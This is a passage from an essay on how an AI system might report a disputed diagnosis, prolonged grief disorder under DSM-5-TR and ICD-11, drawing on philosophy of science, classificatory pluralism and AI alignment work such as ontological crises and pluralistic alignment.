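The first step removes much of the apparent conflict in Elena's case. "She may meet the ICD-11 criteria" and "she doesn't meet the DSM-5-TR criteria" are both true, so a doctor who uses ICD-11 and one who uses DSM-5-TR need not disagree about any facts about her. They might still disagree about a prediction, such as whether most people in her state will recover within four months without therapy, and evidence bears on that disagreement.

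The later steps suggest that a system should suspend judgement about such a prediction, tell the doctor so, and propose another assessment at a set date. The study of widowed people is relevant but not decisive, because Elena is younger and lost a sister. Researchers on both sides are presumably peers, so the system should not simply back whichever side appears more often in its training text.

Ward and colleagues say that the procedure does not cover ethical disagreements. Yet at the sixth step they advise researchers to consider the consequences of being wrong and, when peers disagree, to choose the claim that would do less harm. To follow this advice, somebody has to decide which harms are worse, so the procedure needs the kind of judgement that it sets aside at the start. It is also untested, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they have no example of researchers using it to resolve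 a dispute.

Alexandrova's three rules for mixed claims address the value judgements themselves, which this procedure does not. An example of a mixed claim is that grief therapy benefits people with prolonged grief disorder.

The first rule is to identify the value presuppositions. For example, a study that measures benefit by a fall in scores on a grief questionnaire presupposes that it is better to long for the dead person less. An AI system that cites the study should say how the researchers measured benefit, which often takes only a sentence. Alexandrova also wants researchers to acknowledge the alternatives and to recognize that choosing between them is partly a matter of values, not only convenience.

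AI could help with this rule, though the early evidence is mixed. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn two contested concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, into explicit specifications that people could inspect and challenge. One expert per concept rated the specifications for clarity on a scale from 1 to 5. The more elaborate of two AI methods scored 1 on both concepts, and the simpler method scored 1 on one and 4 on the other. Specifications that the researchers adapted from published work scored only 1 and 2, so people evidently find the task hard too.

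The second rule is to check whether the conclusion holds whichever values people accept. If therapy lowers people's longing, gets them back to work and leaves them more satisfied with their lives, it helps on all three conceptions of benefit, so nobody has to choose between them. Alexandrova's example of a conclusion that fails this check is that economic growth promotes well-being. High income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so the conclusion depends on the measure.

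An AI system can also run the check on definitions of the disorder. In Treml and colleagues' data, between 4.7% and 6.8% of bereaved people had it, depending on the criteria and how the researchers applied them. It is true under every version that a small minority of bereaved Germans have the disorder, but whether Elena has it depends on the version.

A conclusion can pass the check and still be wrong, because the classifications may share a mistake. In 1970 both the DSM and the ICD listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. A system that compared the two would have found agreement and reported the diagnosis with confidence. The check's reliability depends on the range of views it includes.

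When a conclusion fails the check, the third rule is to consult the people concerned. Alexandrova's example is the British statistics office, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 what a measure of national well-being should include. The resulting measure combined happiness and life satisfaction with indicators such as life expectancy. For other mixed claims, Alexandrova proposes small moderated discussions among scholars, the researchers who take the measurements, the officials who will use them, and a representative sample of the people affected.

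A developer could use such a group to decide what the system should do by default with people like Elena, but could not convene one for every patient. Alexandrova admits that the exercises are expensive and may not be worth the cost. The system can still ask Elena what she wants from treatment and whether a diagnosis would help or upset her. Her answers are the best available evidence about what would benefit her, though they cannot establish whether the DSM's rule is a good one.

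### Separate classifications for separate aims

Elena's insurer, her therapist and a researcher who studies grief need different things from a classification. Wang's classificatory pluralism would let each use a different one. It consists of three claims:

- We can judge a classification only relative to the aims people use it for.
- Several classifications of the same phenomena can be correct, though not every classification is.
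- Treating one classification as the standard for every purpose creates conflicts, because different aims favor different classifications.

For Elena, this might mean an administrative category that entitles her to care, a description of her problems for the therapist, and a continuous grief score for the researcher. Software can store all three much more easily than a paper form could. The system would then not need a single answer to the question of whether she has the disorder.

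One worry is that clinicians and researchers would lose their common language. Wang replies that they could map one classification onto another, as biologists do with different taxonomies. But such maps lose information. For prolonged grief disorder, for example, ICD-11 lists difficulty accepting the death, which DSM-5-TR does not, and ICD-11 sets no minimum number of symptoms. So a program can't infer from the fact that a patient meets one manual's criteria whether she meets the other's.

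A more practical worry is that the purposes are hard to separate, since an insurer wants to know whether somebody is ill before it pays. Wang answers that clinicians already separate them to some extent. They often use the official criteria for billing, but they recognize disorders by comparing patients with typical cases, and describe them in notes and rating scales. Wang also thinks the present arrangement does harm, because using diagnoses to allocate care pressures clinicians to give diagnoses that don't fit.

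This is persuasive about what insurers should do, but it doesn't help Elena this week. Until an insurer agrees to pay for severe grief without a diagnosis, the system can separate the purposes only in its own output. It could give the doctor a full description and say that the DSM diagnosis isn't available yet. It should not invent a diagnosis to fill the box. Wang's last worry also remains, which is that patients may treat a category made for one purpose as a fact about who they are.

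### Goals and concepts in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to pursue what people want, have met a related problem. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considered an agent whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

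Something similar could happen to a hospital program whose goal is to reduce the number of patients with "persistent complex bereavement disorder". DSM-5 listed that condition for further study, and the APA replaced it with prolonged grief disorder in 2022. The program would then need to translate its goal. De Blanc suggested finding the translation between the old and new models that makes them behave as similarly as possible, then using it to carry the goal over.

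Treml and colleagues' figures provide a simplified example. Suppose a program earns one point for each person it finds who meets the DSM-5-TR criteria, and the hospital then switches to ICD-11. Of the 57 people who met the ICD-11 criteria, 41 also met the DSM-5-TR criteria, so finding one of them is worth about 0.72 points on average. Only nine of the 1,005 people who did not meet the ICD-11 criteria met the DSM-5-TR criteria, so finding one of them is worth about 0.01 points.

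The translation preserves the old goal as well as the data allow, including any flaws. If the hospital switched because it had decided that people like Elena should get help sooner, a faithful translation would work against that decision. People have to decide whether a new category only describes the old target better or corrects it. De Blanc's agents also had explicit goals, which a chatbot usually lacks, so the closest equivalent in practice may be a performance target or a benchmark.

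In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), Sunayana Rane and colleagues argue that AI systems and people need to share concepts before they can share values. They analyze systems that infer what a person wants from what the person does. If such a system is wrong about the concepts the person uses, it can draw systematically wrong conclusions about the person's values.

Elena might say that she wants to "get better". A system trained on symptom scores could take this to mean that she wants to stop longing for her sister. But she might mean that she wants to go back to work and see her friends while still missing her sister every day. The two readings favor different treatments, and the system can ask her which is right. Her answer would not settle which concept of disorder a health service should use when patients and doctors have different ones.

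*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect different views. An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers. A steerable one answers from whichever perspective the user selects. A distributional one gives answers in the same proportions as a given population would.

The first two correspond roughly to reporting what several manuals say and to naming one manual. The third suits simulated opinion surveys much better than diagnosis. If 60% of psychiatrists would call Elena ill, a distributional model would tell six in ten patients like her that they were ill and the other four that they were well, even though the patients did not differ.

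Mushkani objects that a system can have what he calls outcome pluralism, meaning varied answers, without procedural pluralism, meaning that the people affected have a say over the categories behind those answers. A system that reports both manuals' rules has some outcome pluralism but no procedural pluralism. For example, both manuals set the same waiting period whether an adult has lost a child or an elderly parent, and a system that reports only the manuals' rules does not address whether that is reasonable.

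AI developers also publish norms for contested questions. Anthropic asks its Claude models, in their January 2026 constitution, to give balanced information where reasonable people disagree, but not to create false balance where the evidence is clear. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to describe significant views fairly and to give each attention in proportion to its support. These norms favor telling Elena's doctor about both manuals. They are too general to settle which manual should determine the code on her form, or how much support a cut-off has when it was chosen partly out of fear of a backlash.

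### Matching the policy to the dispute

No policy is best for every dispute. The choice depends largely on whether people disagree about a category's existence, its boundary, its consequences or its aims:

| What people disagree about | Suitable policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the category should exist | Describe the person without the label, and explain the dispute if the label matters to them | Whether severe grief is ever a disorder |
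| Where the boundary lies | Name the manual and edition, and report another manual if it would change the answer | Six months or twelve |
| What the consequences will be | Estimate the likely outcomes and weight them by credence | Whether therapy now would help Elena |
| Which aims come first | Give separate outputs for separate purposes | A code for the insurer and a description for the therapist |

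It is appropriate for an AI system to defer to one manual when a law, contract or form specifies that manual, as long as the system names it. Abstaining is appropriate when somebody else can get information that the system lacks, such as how long people in Elena's community usually mourn, but it is a poor response to a dispute that a specialist can't resolve either. When someone may be in danger, the system should recommend whatever is right under every classification before it discusses any of them.

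The system would therefore begin by suggesting that Elena's doctor ask about suicidal thoughts and check for depression. It would then explain that DSM-5-TR rules out the diagnosis for another four months, while ICD-11 permits it if her grief has been intense for more than six months and clearly exceeds the norms of her culture. It would add that the evidence doesn't decisively favor either cut-off, and that many people in her position improve within months but many don't. It would recommend helping Elena with sleep and isolation now and discussing with her whether to start grief therapy or wait.

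This answer is longer than a diagnostic code, and a busy doctor may not read it all. The system could put the urgent advice and the DSM result in the first two sentences and leave the rest for doctors who want it. Models also may not produce such an answer reliably, since the best model in *MENTALBENCH* usually failed to give both diagnoses when two disorders fitted the evidence.

Developers could test this by giving a model Elena's case many times and changing one detail at a time. Changing the manual from DSM-5-TR to ICD-11 should change the diagnosis but not the advice about safety. Moving the death from eight months ago to thirteen should make the DSM diagnosis possible. Adding a suicidal remark should make the response more urgent under both manuals. A model would fail if it gave the same confident diagnosis every time or if it answered every version by saying that experts disagree.
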